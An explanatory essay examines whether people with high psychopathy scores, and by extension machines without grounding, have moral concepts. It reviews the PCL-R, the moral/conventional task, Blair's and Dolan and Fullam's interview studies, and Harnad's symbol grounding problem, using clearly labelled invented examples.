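# Psychopathy, the moral/conventional distinction and whether machines can have moral concepts

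## The question, the test and the terms

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion and persistent antisocial conduct. People who have these traits to a high degree usually know which acts others condemn, and will generally say that hitting is wrong if asked. It is less clear whether they mean the same thing by "wrong" as other people do. A colour-blind person can learn from others that ripe tomatoes and fire engines are red, and can then use the word correctly most of the time without seeing red as others do. Some psychologists and philosophers suspect that people with high psychopathy scores use moral words in roughly this way.

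The suspicion comes largely from one kind of test. Most people, including small children, think a teacher can make talking in class acceptable by allowing it, but can't make hitting someone acceptable that way. Psychologists call this difference the moral/conventional distinction. Since a 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair, some of them have reported that people with high psychopathy scores draw it less sharply. Some writers on machine ethics have extended this idea to artificial systems. If moral words get their meaning from a felt response to suffering, a system with no such response, or with no senses at all, might use those words fluently without having moral concepts.

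### Psychopathy and the PCL-R

The psychologist Robert Hare developed the most widely used measure of psychopathy, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads the case files, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2 according to how well it fits, giving a total from 0 to 40. Hare and Neumann (2009), in *Psychopathy*, sort 18 of the items into four groups called facets. The other two items count only towards the total.

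| Facet | Items | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; conning and manipulation | 8 |
| Affective | lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; callousness and lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
| Lifestyle | need for stimulation; parasitic lifestyle; lack of realistic long-term goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility | 10 |
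| Antisocial | poor behavioural controls; early behavioural problems; juvenile delinquency; revocation of conditional release; criminal versatility | 10 |
| (no facet) | promiscuous sexual behaviour; many short-term marital relationships | 4 |

Only the affective facet bears directly on how someone responds to another person's suffering, and it supplies at most 8 of the 40 points. The other 16 items add up to 32, so a person could in principle score 30 without any points for lack of remorse or empathy. Such a lopsided profile is unlikely, because the facets correlate substantially with one another. Still, high scorers may differ in how blunted their feelings are.

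A score of 30 is the usual threshold for classing someone as "psychopathic". About 15% of the male offenders and 10% of the female offenders whom Hare described reached it. Some European studies use 25 instead, because European offenders tend to score lower than North American ones. *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy* reports a mean of 19.33 in one German forensic sample, where only 26% reached even the lower threshold. Neither threshold marks a natural boundary. Hare and Neumann accept the statistical evidence that psychopathy varies by degree, so "people with high psychopathy scores" is more accurate than "psychopaths".

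Raters do not always agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *Predicting Institutional Violence* lists 0.87 for research settings but a range from 0.45 to 0.92 for prisons and clinics. Researchers who work with younger people use related instruments, including a youth version of the checklist and, for children, ratings by parents and teachers. Self-report questionnaires are cheap, but people can distort their answers to look better, and the results correlate only moderately with interview-based scores.

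Psychopathy is a construct that researchers use, and that forensic clinicians use mostly to estimate the risk that an offender will reoffend. It is not an official psychiatric diagnosis. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin’s role* (Ferreira-Nascimento, Freire and Prata, 2025) notes that the current American diagnostic manual includes antisocial personality disorder but not psychopathy. Most people with PCL-R scores of 30 or more meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, but most people with the disorder do not score that high, and in prisons and clinics the disorder is at least three times as common as such scores. A person can qualify for the diagnosis through a long record of deceit, aggression and irresponsibility, without the lack of empathy typical of psychopathy. A study of people with antisocial personality disorder therefore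 provides rather little evidence about how a missing response to suffering affects moral thought.

### The moral/conventional distinction

The test grew out of a dispute about children. Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading psychologist of moral development in the 1960s and 1970s, held that young children have a single idea of wrongness, roughly "what gets punished", and that they separate morality from convention only as they mature. His student Elliot Turiel doubted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel and his collaborators, among them Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, set out to show that children treat moral and conventional rules differently from an early age.

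Their idea was that some acts have bad effects whatever the rules are. Unprovoked hitting hurts the other person whether or not a school forbids it. Calling a college teacher by a first name harms nobody in itself, and is a breach only where people have settled on "professor". Nucci illustrates the difference in *Social Domain Theory* with an interview of a four-year-old girl at her preschool. She had just seen a boy hit another child too hard. Asked whether that would be all right if there were no rule about it, she said no, "because he could get hurt and start to cry." She had also seen some children being noisy, and she said that would be fine if there were no rule against it.

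To turn this into a test, Turiel based two questions on philosophers' attempts to define morality. When a participant judges an act to be wrong, researchers ask whether it would also be wrong in another school, country or time (generality), and whether it would still be wrong if the relevant authority allowed it (authority independence). They classify the judgement as moral if the participant answers yes to both questions, and as conventional if the participant answers no to both. They also ask for reasons, and expect participants to cite harm, justice or rights in moral cases and rules, customs or punishment in conventional ones.

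"Moral" in this literature is the opposite of "non-moral", so a moral judgement can be mistaken or even repugnant. Someone who considers eating beef an outrage in every country, whatever the law allows, has made a moral judgement by Turiel's criteria, whether or not readers agree with it. The question about high scorers is therefore whether they make moral judgements at all, not whether they judge correctly or behave well. The test can answer that question only if Turiel picked the right criteria, and philosophers had argued for decades about the definition of morality without agreeing on one.

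### The task, with a worked example

Most of the psychopathy studies use some version of the same short interview. *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders* (Dolan and Fullam, 2010) gives the stories and the scoring in full. The interviewer reads out eight stories about events at school and asks four questions after each one. Four of the stories are moral: one child hits another, a child knocks another over, a child smashes the school piano, and a child takes another's bag. The other four are conventional: a boy wears a skirt, two children talk in class, a child walks out of the classroom without permission, and a child turns his back on the teacher.

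1. Is it OK to do this? "No" scores 1 and "yes" scores 0, which gives a total from 0 to 4 for each set of four stories.
2. How bad was it, from 1 to 10? Each set can reach 40.
3. Why is it bad? The researchers sort the reasons into those that mention the victim's welfare ("it will hurt him") and those that appeal to what is acceptable.
4. Would it be OK if the teacher said that anybody could do it? "No" again scores 1 and "yes" 0.

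The last question matters most because it tests authority independence. The other three are about the school with its normal rules in force.

Suppose a respondent, Anna, answers in the typical way. She says that none of the eight acts is OK. She rates the hitting 8, the knocking over 8, the piano 9 and the bag 7, a total of 32. She rates the skirt 2, the talking 3, the walking out 5 and the turned back 4, a total of 14. When the interviewer asks her to suppose that the teacher allows everything, Anna accepts all four conventional acts and none of the moral ones. Researchers expect even very young participants to answer this way. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even if adults had given permission.

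Ben draws no distinction. He rates every story 8, explains each time that people just shouldn't do that, and insists that all eight acts would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them. Carl draws no distinction either, but his answers run the other way. He rates every story 3, says each time that it is against the rules, and thinks the teacher's permission would make all eight acts fine. (All three respondents are invented.)

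| Moral stories / conventional stories | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not OK (0–4) | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Seriousness (4–40) | 32 / 14 | 32 / 32 | 12 / 12 |
| Reasons that mention a victim (0–4) | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Still not OK if the teacher allows it (0–4) | 4 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Difference in the row above | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ben and Carl both have a difference score of zero, but they seem to hold opposite views. Carl fits the popular picture of someone for whom morality is only a set of other people's rules. Ben, if we take him at his word, thinks a teacher's permission can't make talking in class acceptable, any more than it could make assault acceptable. Researchers call answers like Ben's over-classification, because they treat conventional breaches, too, as wrong whatever an authority says. A report that some group "fails to make the distinction" is hard to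 interpret without knowing which of the two patterns the group produced.

The example also shows that the test is coarse. Each set has four stories, so one changed answer to the authority question moves the difference between the sets by a quarter of its normal range. If a respondent thinks, as Anna does, that school rules are worth keeping, the first question cannot separate the two sets at all. Some of the stories are also imperfect examples of their type. Smashing a piano physically injures nobody, and turning one's back on a teacher may well hurt the teacher's feelings. Many respondents today would see nothing wrong with a boy wearing a skirt, so for them "how bad was it?" has no sensible answer.

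### Grounding and empathy

What would Ben need, beyond saying "wrong" in the right places, in order to mean it? One answer draws on a problem in the theory of computing. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad compared systems that manipulate symbols according to their shapes, as a conventional computer program does, to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. A Chinese speaker could interpret the characters, but then the meaning is in the speaker's head. The learner needs symbol grounding, which is a connection between a symbol and its object that does not run only through other symbols.

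Harnad's proposed solution, published in 1990, starts with the senses. The system forms internal copies of the patterns that things cast on its sense organs, which allow it to tell two horses apart. It then learns detectors that keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, which allow it to name a horse when it meets one. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both linked to the senses in this way, the system can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and "zebra" is grounded through those two words. Someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight from the definition.

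The zebra example matters for moral words. If "wrong" is like "zebra", a person or a machine might build its meaning from words that are already grounded, such as "harm" and "intend", without any special experience of wrongness. If it is like "red", no definition will be enough. The original problem was also narrower than later uses of it suggest. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own, whether or not the system understands anything, and his question concerned only symbolic AI. He saw neural networks, which current AI relies on, as part of the remedy.

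Harnad's scheme relies only on perceptual grounding, which links words to the senses, as "red" is linked to seeing red things. For moral words, another candidate is affective grounding, which links words to felt responses such as distress at another's pain. Psychologists have explored a similar contrast in word meaning. According to *Words hurt*, one theory holds that concrete words draw on sensory and motor experience and abstract words on inner emotional states, though more recent data suggest that this is true of only a limited number of abstract concepts. *The experiential basis of concepts* suggests that abstract meanings depend on linguistic and social associations as well as emotional ones. It is therefore an open question how much of the meaning of "wrong" comes from feeling, even in people with ordinary feelings.

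Perceptual grounding can exist without affective grounding. A security camera with good image recognition arguably has perceptual grounding, but it has no affective grounding. People with high psychopathy scores see the victim's face and hear the crying, so if they lack anything, it is the emotional response.

There is a parallel division within empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels, and a successful con artist needs a good deal of it. Affective empathy is having a feeling that responds to or matches the other person's. The two feelings can differ, as when an adult who sees a frightened child feels concern but no fear. According to Ferreira-Nascimento and colleagues, researchers usually measure cognitive empathy by asking participants to name the emotion in a face, and affective empathy by looking at reactions that do not depend on naming anything.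 Studies generally link psychopathy to weaker affective empathy, while findings on cognitive empathy are mixed.

Affective empathy is easily confused with affective grounding. Affective empathy is an emotional reaction to a person, whereas affective grounding is a relation between such reactions and a word. Someone could wince whenever they see a person hurt and still have learned the word "wrong" entirely from rules. Someone else could have learned the word through childhood distress at other children's tears, and still use it well after decades in a job have dulled that distress.

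### The four-step argument

The reasoning that leads from the school stories to a conclusion about machines goes like this:

1. People with high psychopathy scores draw a weaker moral/conventional distinction than other people do.
2. The cause is a missing emotional response to other people's distress.
3. So people with high psychopathy scores lack the moral concept, and not only the motive to act on it.
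4. A machine without perceptual grounding lacks the moral concept likewise.

Each step can fail separately. The first, a claim about answers in an interview, would fail if the difference disappeared in larger or better-controlled samples, or if it depended on how the interviewer phrased the questions.

The emotional explanation could be wrong even if the difference in answers is real. *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (Blair, 2007) gives the standard version. Most people find the distress of others unpleasant, and as children they come to associate that unpleasantness with the acts that cause the distress. Unlike talking in class, hitting makes someone cry, whether or not a rule forbids it. A child who barely reacts to crying would have only the rules to go by. This mechanism is plausible, but a respondent might give the same answers for other reasons,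 for example because they have trouble with hypothetical questions or want to impress the interviewer. Blair's account is also about how people acquire the distinction, which leaves open whether an adult needs the emotion to keep using it.

The third step moves the argument from psychology to philosophy. Some philosophers have concluded from the test results that people with high scores "do not mean what the rest of us mean" by moral terms, a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from Kennett and Fine. A less dramatic possibility is that these people fully understand the terms but do not care. Similarly, a smoker who ignores the statistics has the concept of danger but lacks enough motivation to act on it. People may also have a concept to different degrees, so someone could grasp only part of what "wrong" involves.

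The fourth step moves from people to machines and from affective to perceptual grounding. *Scales and Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics* (Schmidtke and Coelho, 2022) applies a version of it to self-driving cars. A differently built system might acquire by some other route a capacity that humans can acquire only through feeling. The first three steps, if sound, show what happens to someone who perceives distress and does not respond to it. That would be relevant to a machine without feelings. Applying it to a machine without senses would require a further premise, for example that nothing can respond to suffering it cannot perceive.

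The argument needs every step to hold, so someone moderately confident in each step should be much less confident in the whole argument. If they give the first step a probability of 80%, and each later step 80% assuming the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is about 41%. The conclusion could still be true if a step failed. Machines might lack moral concepts for reasons unrelated to psychopathy, and Harnad's dictionary argument, if it works at all, does not depend on psychopathy.

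## Interview studies of adult offenders, children and adolescents

The first step of the four-step argument is a claim about the answers people give. The most direct evidence for it comes from studies in which an interviewer reads out the school stories and participants judge each act with no hint about how many acts are of each kind. Blair, alone or with colleagues, published several such studies, including two with adults in 1995 and two with children in 1997 and 2001. Dolan and Fullam published one with adolescents in 2010. In each of these five studies, high scorers drew a weaker distinction on at least one question, but the question varied between studies. High scorers were also unusually strict in one study and unusually lenient in another.

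The questions about reasons and about the teacher's permission matter most. Blair, Marsh and colleagues report in *Neuro-Cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* that ordinary people consider some conventional breaches more serious than some moral ones, but reliably separate the two kinds when they give reasons or imagine that the rule has been removed. A group could therefore answer the questions about permissibility and seriousness as everyone else does and still lack the distinction Turiel had in mind.

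### An early study of troubled children

Researchers tested the moral/conventional distinction on children with behavioural problems long before anyone applied it to psychopathy. *Behavioral Disordered Children's Conceptions of Moral, Conventional, and Personal Issues* (Nucci and Herman, 1982) describes sorting tasks given to 42 American fourth graders (typically aged nine or ten), 20 of whom had behavioural disorders. Nucci and Herman wanted to know whether the children with behavioural disorders distinguished between moral, conventional and personal acts. Personal acts are those that most children regard as their own business, such as choosing a friend.

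Later reviewers count this among the studies in which children with developmental or behavioural problems showed the usual pattern. If they are right, behaving badly does not by itself stop children from drawing the moral/conventional distinction. The study provides little evidence about callousness, because "behavioural disorder" is a broad label and many children who have one presumably feel for others as much as their classmates do.

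### Blair's adult patients

In 1995 Blair presented the school stories to ten men with high psychopathy scores and to a comparison group. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, the participants were psychiatric hospital patients legally classified as having "Psychopathic Disorder". English law defined that category by aggressive or irresponsible conduct, so a patient could belong to it without a high PCL-R score, and Blair needed the checklist to identify the high scorers.

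According to the philosopher David Sackris in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Blair scored the men from their files, left out four of the 20 items and adjusted the totals to make up for them. The adjusted mean was 31.6. If the adjustment was proportional, the mean before adjustment was about 25 out of a possible 32, and each point a rater gave added 1.25 to the adjusted total. Blair did not report how many of the ten men fell below the usual threshold of 30.

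Blair expected these men to answer like Carl, the invented respondent who thinks a teacher's permission makes everything fine. They answered more like Ben, tending to say that the conventional acts, too, would be wrong whatever the teacher said. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the comparison group did when explaining why an act was bad. Six of the ten failed to draw the distinction in the normal way.

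Six of the ten men failed, but the sample is so small that the standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among similar patients runs from about 26% to 88%. If high psychopathy scores made the distinction impossible to draw, the other four men should have failed too. A defender of the argument could reply that those four may have had milder emotional deficits, since the total score combines the affective items with 16 others (fewer here, depending on which four Blair dropped). That is possible, but the claim would then be about blunted emotion, and comparing total scores cannot test it.

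The direction of the result is also hard to explain, and Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, calls it "somewhat mysterious". If these men did not understand that some wrongs are independent of authority, one would expect them to say that hitting is acceptable when the teacher allows it. Instead they said that talking in class is wrong even when the teacher allows it. Levy mentions the possibility that for such people all norms are moral, while Blair suspected that men hoping for release wanted to look reformed.

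Later the same year, Blair, Jones, Clark and Smith published a second adult study, "Is the psychopath morally insane?". Their high scorers again judged moral and conventional acts equally impermissible, but not equally serious. Someone who rates a punch as worse than chatter evidently sees some difference between them, though it need not be the one the test is meant to detect. Levy points out that pinching someone hurts, yet may well be a less serious wrong than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. A person could rank acts by seriousness competently, perhaps from the punishments they attract, without dividing them into two kinds.

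The second study does count against the common criticism that attempts to replicate the 1995 result have failed. Sackris writes that they "have failed without exception" and lists five. One appears to be a study of skin responses to upsetting pictures, and another used moral dilemmas instead of the school stories, so neither repeated Blair's interview. Dolan and Fullam, also listed, describe their result as a partial replication. The list omits the second adult study and the studies of children. It would be fairer to say that the attempts have been few and their results mixed, especially since Blair's own group made most of the attempts.

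### The studies of children

Researchers who work with children look for early forms of the same traits. The central ones are called callous-unemotional traits, which *Callous-Unemotional Traits, Harm-Effect Moral Reasoning, and Bullying Among Swedish Children* describes as a lack of remorse, little concern for other people's feelings or one's own performance, and superficial emotion. Blair studied children with psychopathic traits in 1997, and Blair, Monson and Frederickson studied a larger sample in 2001.

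Dolan and Fullam summarise both studies question by question. Under the school's normal rules, children with high scores and comparison children gave similar answers about whether the acts were permissible and how serious they were. When the interviewer asked the children to suppose that the teacher allowed the act, those with high scores distinguished less between the two kinds of act than the comparison children did.

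These results are stronger evidence than a count of two nulls and one positive finding suggests, because the difference appeared in both studies on the question that most reliably separates the two kinds of act in ordinary respondents. The stories about teachers and classrooms also suited the children, who had less reason than Blair's patients to pretend to have reformed, since nobody was going to decide on their release. Children do have their own reasons for telling an adult what the adult seems to want, so this removes only part of the worry about strategic answers.

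It is unclear how the gap closed. The children may have thought, like Carl, that the teacher could permit hitting, or, like Ben, that the teacher could not permit talking.

### Dolan and Fullam's adolescents

Dolan and Fullam interviewed 115 boys aged 13 to 18 in secure care or young offender institutions in north-west England, a much larger sample than in Blair's first study. All the boys met the criteria for conduct disorder, the diagnosis for young people who persistently break rules and violate other people's rights. Dolan and Fullam excluded anyone with another psychiatric disorder, a head injury or an IQ below 70, and anyone using illicit drugs or prescription medication. The boys' offences ranged from drug offences and theft to homicide, and their mean IQ was 86.

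Trained researchers rated the boys on the youth version of the checklist. In a check on ten cases, two raters agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.96. The interviewer read out the stories Blair had used with adults and children, in random order. The interviewer did not know the boys' scores, which guards against expectations affecting how the answers were heard.

There is no agreed threshold for psychopathy on the youth checklist, so Dolan and Fullam divided the sample roughly into thirds. The low group (39 boys) scored 18 or less, the medium group (31) scored between 18 and 24, and the high group (45) scored above 24. "High" is therefore a weaker label here than in Blair's study, where the mean was 31.6 on the adult scale. All three groups were young offenders with conduct disorder, so comparing them would not reveal whether conduct disorder itself weakens the moral/conventional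 distinction.

With the normal rules in force, the three groups did not differ in how well they separated the two kinds of act. Boys in the high group tended to judge both kinds, such as hitting and walking out of class, more permissible than the low group did, and to rate the conventional acts as less serious. This is close to the reverse of what Blair found in adults, where his patients treated breaches of classroom etiquette as if they were moral wrongs. Rating only the conventional acts as less serious would, if anything, widen the gap between the two kinds.

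When the teacher gave permission, the high group drew a weaker distinction than the medium group. Dolan and Fullam had predicted that the question about permission would reveal the clearest impairment, so this result is evidence for Blair's hypothesis. It would be stronger evidence if the difference had been between the high and low groups, because those groups should differ most if psychopathic traits steadily weaken the distinction. Three groups also allow three comparisons on each question, so with several questions, one isolated difference could have arisen by chance.

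The finding of no difference under normal rules is also limited by the small sample. If the high group's distinction really were weaker than the low group's by 0.4 standard deviations (two-fifths of the typical spread in scores), a conventional significance test with 45 boys in one group and 39 in the other would miss the difference slightly more often than it would detect it. The study therefore makes a very large deficit in young offenders unlikely but cannot exclude a modest one.

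Levy reads the study as showing that high scorers could tell moral from conventional acts but "could not reliably use authority-independence as a criterion". That reading goes further than the result, because a group can have a lower average than another and still mostly get the question right.

### Strict and lenient answers

Later authors often cite the 1995, 1997, 2001 and 2010 studies together as evidence that people with psychopathic traits fail to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, but the studies' results conflict. The conflict is easy to miss because the task is usually summarized as a difference score, which can shrink either because participants treat moral wrongs more like conventional ones or because they treat conventional wrongs more like moral ones.

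Suppose that an ordinary group says "still not OK" to an average of 3.5 of the four moral stories after the teacher has given permission, and to 0.5 of the four conventional ones. A second group is stricter about everything. Its members say "not OK" to two more stories of each kind, as far as the scale allows. A third group is more lenient about everything, and says it to two fewer. (The figures are invented.)

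| Still not OK if the teacher allows it (average, 0–4) | Moral stories | Conventional stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Stricter group | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| More lenient group | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The difference halves in both cases. The stricter group can hardly become stricter about the moral stories, so nearly all of its change is in the conventional ones, while the more lenient group can hardly become more lenient about the conventional stories, so its change is in the moral ones. A general tendency to judge more strictly or more leniently would be enough to explain these results, without either group having lost a special ability to tell the two kinds of story apart.

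Blair's adults resemble the stricter group. Dolan and Fullam's high scorers tended to be more lenient, and general leniency might explain most of their results. With the rules in force, people usually condemn both kinds of act, so both scores start high and can fall by the same amount. An ordinary group might average 3.8 for the moral stories and 3.0 for the conventional ones, and a more lenient group 3.3 and 2.5. The difference is 0.8 in each case, which would fit the finding that the groups did not differ under normal rules. If the same leniency carried over to the question about permission, the conventional score would soon reach zero while the moral score kept falling, so the gap would narrow there. This is a conjecture, since a narrower gap does not show which answers changed, but boys who understood the distinction perfectly well could produce the observed pattern in this way.

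The direction matters to the rest of the four-step argument. Answers like Carl's suggest a morality learned purely as rules, whereas someone who answers like Ben is at least using the idea of a wrong that does not depend on authority, even if he applies it far too widely or doesn't believe what he is saying. All of the studies support the first step to some extent if it means only that the gap is smaller, but Blair's first study is evidence against it if it means that high scorers see moral rules as mere conventions.

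### The reasons participants gave

The third question, "Why is it bad?", comes closer to showing what participants think makes an act wrong. Whether an act has a victim strongly influences how ordinary children classify it. Blair and colleagues describe an experiment by Smetana in which the forbidden act had a nonsense name. When children heard that someone had "done dool" and made another child cry, they treated dool as a moral wrong. When they heard that the teacher had told the child off for it, they treated it as a breach of convention. The children had not learned a rule about dool, so they must have worked out its status from its effects.

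If high scorers give little weight to victims, they should mention victims less often, and in some of the studies they did. The high-scoring adults in Blair's study referred to the victim's welfare less often than the comparison group. The 1997 study of children found no such difference, but the larger 2001 study found one when the children considered what would happen if the teacher allowed the act. Dolan and Fullam also asked for reasons, but their main findings concern the other three questions.

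The patients' reasons are in one way more informative than their verdicts. A patient who wanted to seem reformed could easily have said "because it would hurt him", as most people do. If he didn't, perhaps he didn't think of the victim, or perhaps he thought respect for rules would impress the interviewer more. The second possibility means the evidence isn't decisive, but a wish to seem reformed explains overly strict verdicts better than it explains a failure to mention victims.

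The coding is crude, however. "It's not acceptable to do that" counts as an appeal to social acceptability even if the speaker has the victim's pain in mind and would have mentioned it if asked again. People's first answers also depend on habit and vocabulary, so boys who have spent years in institutions where staff explain things in terms of rules might well answer in those terms, whatever they feel. Since each set contains only four stories, a difference in reasons between two small groups can come from a handful of remarks.

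### What free interviews can and cannot show

An interview study with a comparison group and an interviewer who does not know the psychopathy scores can show that high scorers answer differently on average. The children's answers to the question about permission are probably the best evidence of this difference. Interview studies are much less suited to showing that anyone lacks a capacity. Sackris, following the philosophers Jurjako and Malatesti, argues that researchers would need to see the same people fail a range of tasks that use the capacity, not just one. The interview studies of high scorers all used versions of a single task.

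The adult results are especially hard to interpret because the stories were set in a school. An interviewer asked men in a secure hospital whether it was all right for a boy to wear a skirt or for two children to talk in class. Some may have answered as they thought a responsible adult should. A parent who says "no, you still shouldn't talk while others are working" is not confused about morality. A man who lives under detailed institutional rules may also understand the question about permission differently from a child at school, because breaking a small rule can have large consequences for him. Stories about adults jumping a queue or committing assault in a pub would have tested the same idea better.

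The theory behind the interview also concerns feeling, but none of the four questions is about how participants would feel if they had done the act themselves. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* reports a study of adolescents that did include questions about emotions. Those with high callous-unemotional traits could identify the appropriate moral emotions in other people, but when they imagined committing antisocial acts themselves, they expected to feel more happiness and excitement than others did, and less guilt and fear. Adolescents with general aggressive and rule-breaking behaviour gave unusual answers about both other people's emotions and their own. An interview limited to verdicts could miss a contrast like this. Dolan and Fullam recommend that future studies of offenders concentrate on the emotional side of moral reasoning.

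Participants can also give whatever answers suit them. Pathological lying and manipulation are both items on the checklist, so high scorers are partly selected for dishonesty, yet the test depends on taking them at their word. The conditions of the interview may therefore matter a good deal. Dolan and Fullam kept the boys' answers confidential from custodial and professional staff, and their high scorers were more lenient than the other boys. That is what one would expect if Blair's patients gave strict answers to impress the people who controlled their release. But the boys were also younger, had lower psychopathy scores and may not have believed the promise of confidentiality, so comparing the two studies cannot show whether Blair's patients were insincere.

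## Explanations of the weak distinction and what each predicts

Insincerity is only one possible explanation of the unusual answers high scorers gave. They may feel too little for victims, as Blair thinks. They may have attended to the wrong part of the question, or found it too hard. Or they may have understood it and not cared. The four-step argument depends on Blair's explanation, because its second step is that a missing emotional response causes these answers. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the test.

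### The violence inhibition mechanism

Some social animals break off an attack when their opponent makes a gesture of submission. In the early 1990s Blair suggested that humans have a similar reflex, the violence inhibition mechanism, and that children need it to develop the moral/conventional distinction. Blair and colleagues describe how it is supposed to work:

1. A child sees someone who looks sad or frightened. The child's body becomes aroused, the child pays attention, and usually freezes. This is unpleasant, and it happens whether or not there is any violence in sight.
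2. When the distress follows an act such as hitting, the child experiences the act and the unpleasant response together.
3. After enough of these pairings, the mere thought of hitting is unpleasant.
4. When an interviewer supposes that the teacher allows hitting, the thought stays unpleasant, because permission would not stop the victim crying. The thought of talking in class has no such feeling attached to it, so without the rule there is nothing left to object to.

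Blair explains in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* why children should learn more from a victim's distress than from physical punishment. People and animals come to fear whatever best predicts something unpleasant. The victim's distress accompanies the act nearly every time, but a parent smacks the child only if the parent is there and finds out, so the child may learn to fear the parent rather than the act.

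A simple formula from the psychology of learning illustrates what a weak response would do. It is not Blair's own. Let V be how unpleasant the thought of hitting has become, starting from 0, and let L be how unpleasant the child finds the victim's distress. Each pairing then changes V as follows:

change in V = rate × (L − V)

With a rate of 0.3 and L = 1, the first pairing raises V to 0.3. The second adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and so on. The table compares this child with one who finds distress a fifth as unpleasant and one who finds it just as unpleasant but learns more slowly.

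| Value of V after | 1 pairing | 2 | 5 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary child (L = 1, rate 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Weak response (L = 0.2, rate 0.3) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Slow learning (L = 1, rate 0.036) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

After five pairings the last two children look the same, but the slow learner eventually catches up. Blair's chapter allows for both kinds of fault. The amygdala, a deep brain structure important for emotional learning, might receive too weak a signal or respond too little to it, which would resemble a low L. Or its connections might strengthen too slowly, which would resemble a low rate. Blair thought researchers were unlikely to separate these possibilities soon. The difference matters here because most children see others cry far more than fifty times, so slow learning would predict a delay in childhood, whereas a weak response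 would predict a lasting difference.

The illustration also shows that a weak response need not erase the distinction. For the second child, hitting ends up at 0.20 and talking in class at 0, so hitting still stands out. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, makes this point about emotional theories in general. People who cannot process emotions lose basic motivation and can hardly act, so high scorers must have some feeling left. Larsen compares their condition to poor eyesight. They should be able to tell that an act is wrong but condemn it less strongly than others do.

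Larsen concludes that normal answers to yes-or-no questions, such as those Cima and colleagues obtained with moral dilemmas, are not evidence against an emotional deficit. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, particularly since Larsen concedes that high scorers might rank wrongs in the usual order and describe them in the usual words. It also weakens the four-step argument, because someone who sorts acts correctly and merely feels less about them does not obviously lack a concept.

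### The integrated emotion systems model

The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that the violence inhibition mechanism explains neither how people judge conventions nor how they distinguish what is wrong from what is merely bad. An earthquake, for example, causes enormous distress, but people don't consider it immoral.

*Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy* (Blair, 2005) compared the mechanism with three rivals, which traced the problem to the frontal lobes, attention or a lack of fear. It then set out Blair's broader theory, the integrated emotion systems model. In it, the amygdala learns the value of objects and acts from what follows them, including pain and other people's happiness as well as their distress. The amygdala passes this information to the medial orbital frontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, which uses it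 to guide choices. High scorers should therefore have trouble learning from several kinds of punishment.

Conventions depend on a separate system that responds to anger. A teacher who faces a chattering class gets angry, and pupils who expect this keep quiet. If the teacher allows talking, pupils no longer expect anger or object to the talking. The model also explains why people mention victims when they give reasons. Activity in the amygdala strengthens attention to whatever set it off, so someone who wonders why hitting seems bad will tend to think of the victim's distress. A person with a weak response to distress should mention victims less, as the high scorers in some of the interview studies did.

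Blair and colleagues answer the earthquake objection by saying that an act is wrong, and not just bad, if someone meant to cause the harm. They count expected harm as intended, and cite an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In the experiment's scenario, a company chairman starts a profitable programme after hearing that it will damage the environment, which he says he doesn't care about. Most participants (85%) said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he was just as indifferent, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Blair and colleagues attribute the difference to the unpleasant thought of the damage, and predict that people with psychopathy will not see the harm as intentional. They also suggest that moral judgements based on disgust may be intact in psychopathy, because disgust relies on other parts of the brain.

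These predictions are useful because they go beyond the school stories. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) adds the prediction that the deficit should be clearer in judgements about causing distress. It argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything.

But the model may not explain enough to support the argument about moral concepts. A year after the proposal about intention, Blair wrote that the model explained how someone might consider an act bad and avoid it, but not how they come to consider it immoral. If learned aversion alone doesn't give ordinary people the idea of immorality, the absence of that aversion in high scorers doesn't show that they lack the idea.

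### The trouble with strict answers

Both versions of the theory predict answers like those of the invented respondent Carl, who accepts both hitting and talking once the teacher allows them. Blair's adult patients answered more like Ben, who still rejects both.

The newer model makes this harder to explain. According to Blair, high scorers seem to recognise and rate conventional breaches and social blunders normally. So the system that responds to anger should be working, and high scorers should judge that talking is fine once the teacher no longer minds. The model predicts unusual answers about hitting and ordinary ones about talking, but the patients gave unusual answers about talking.

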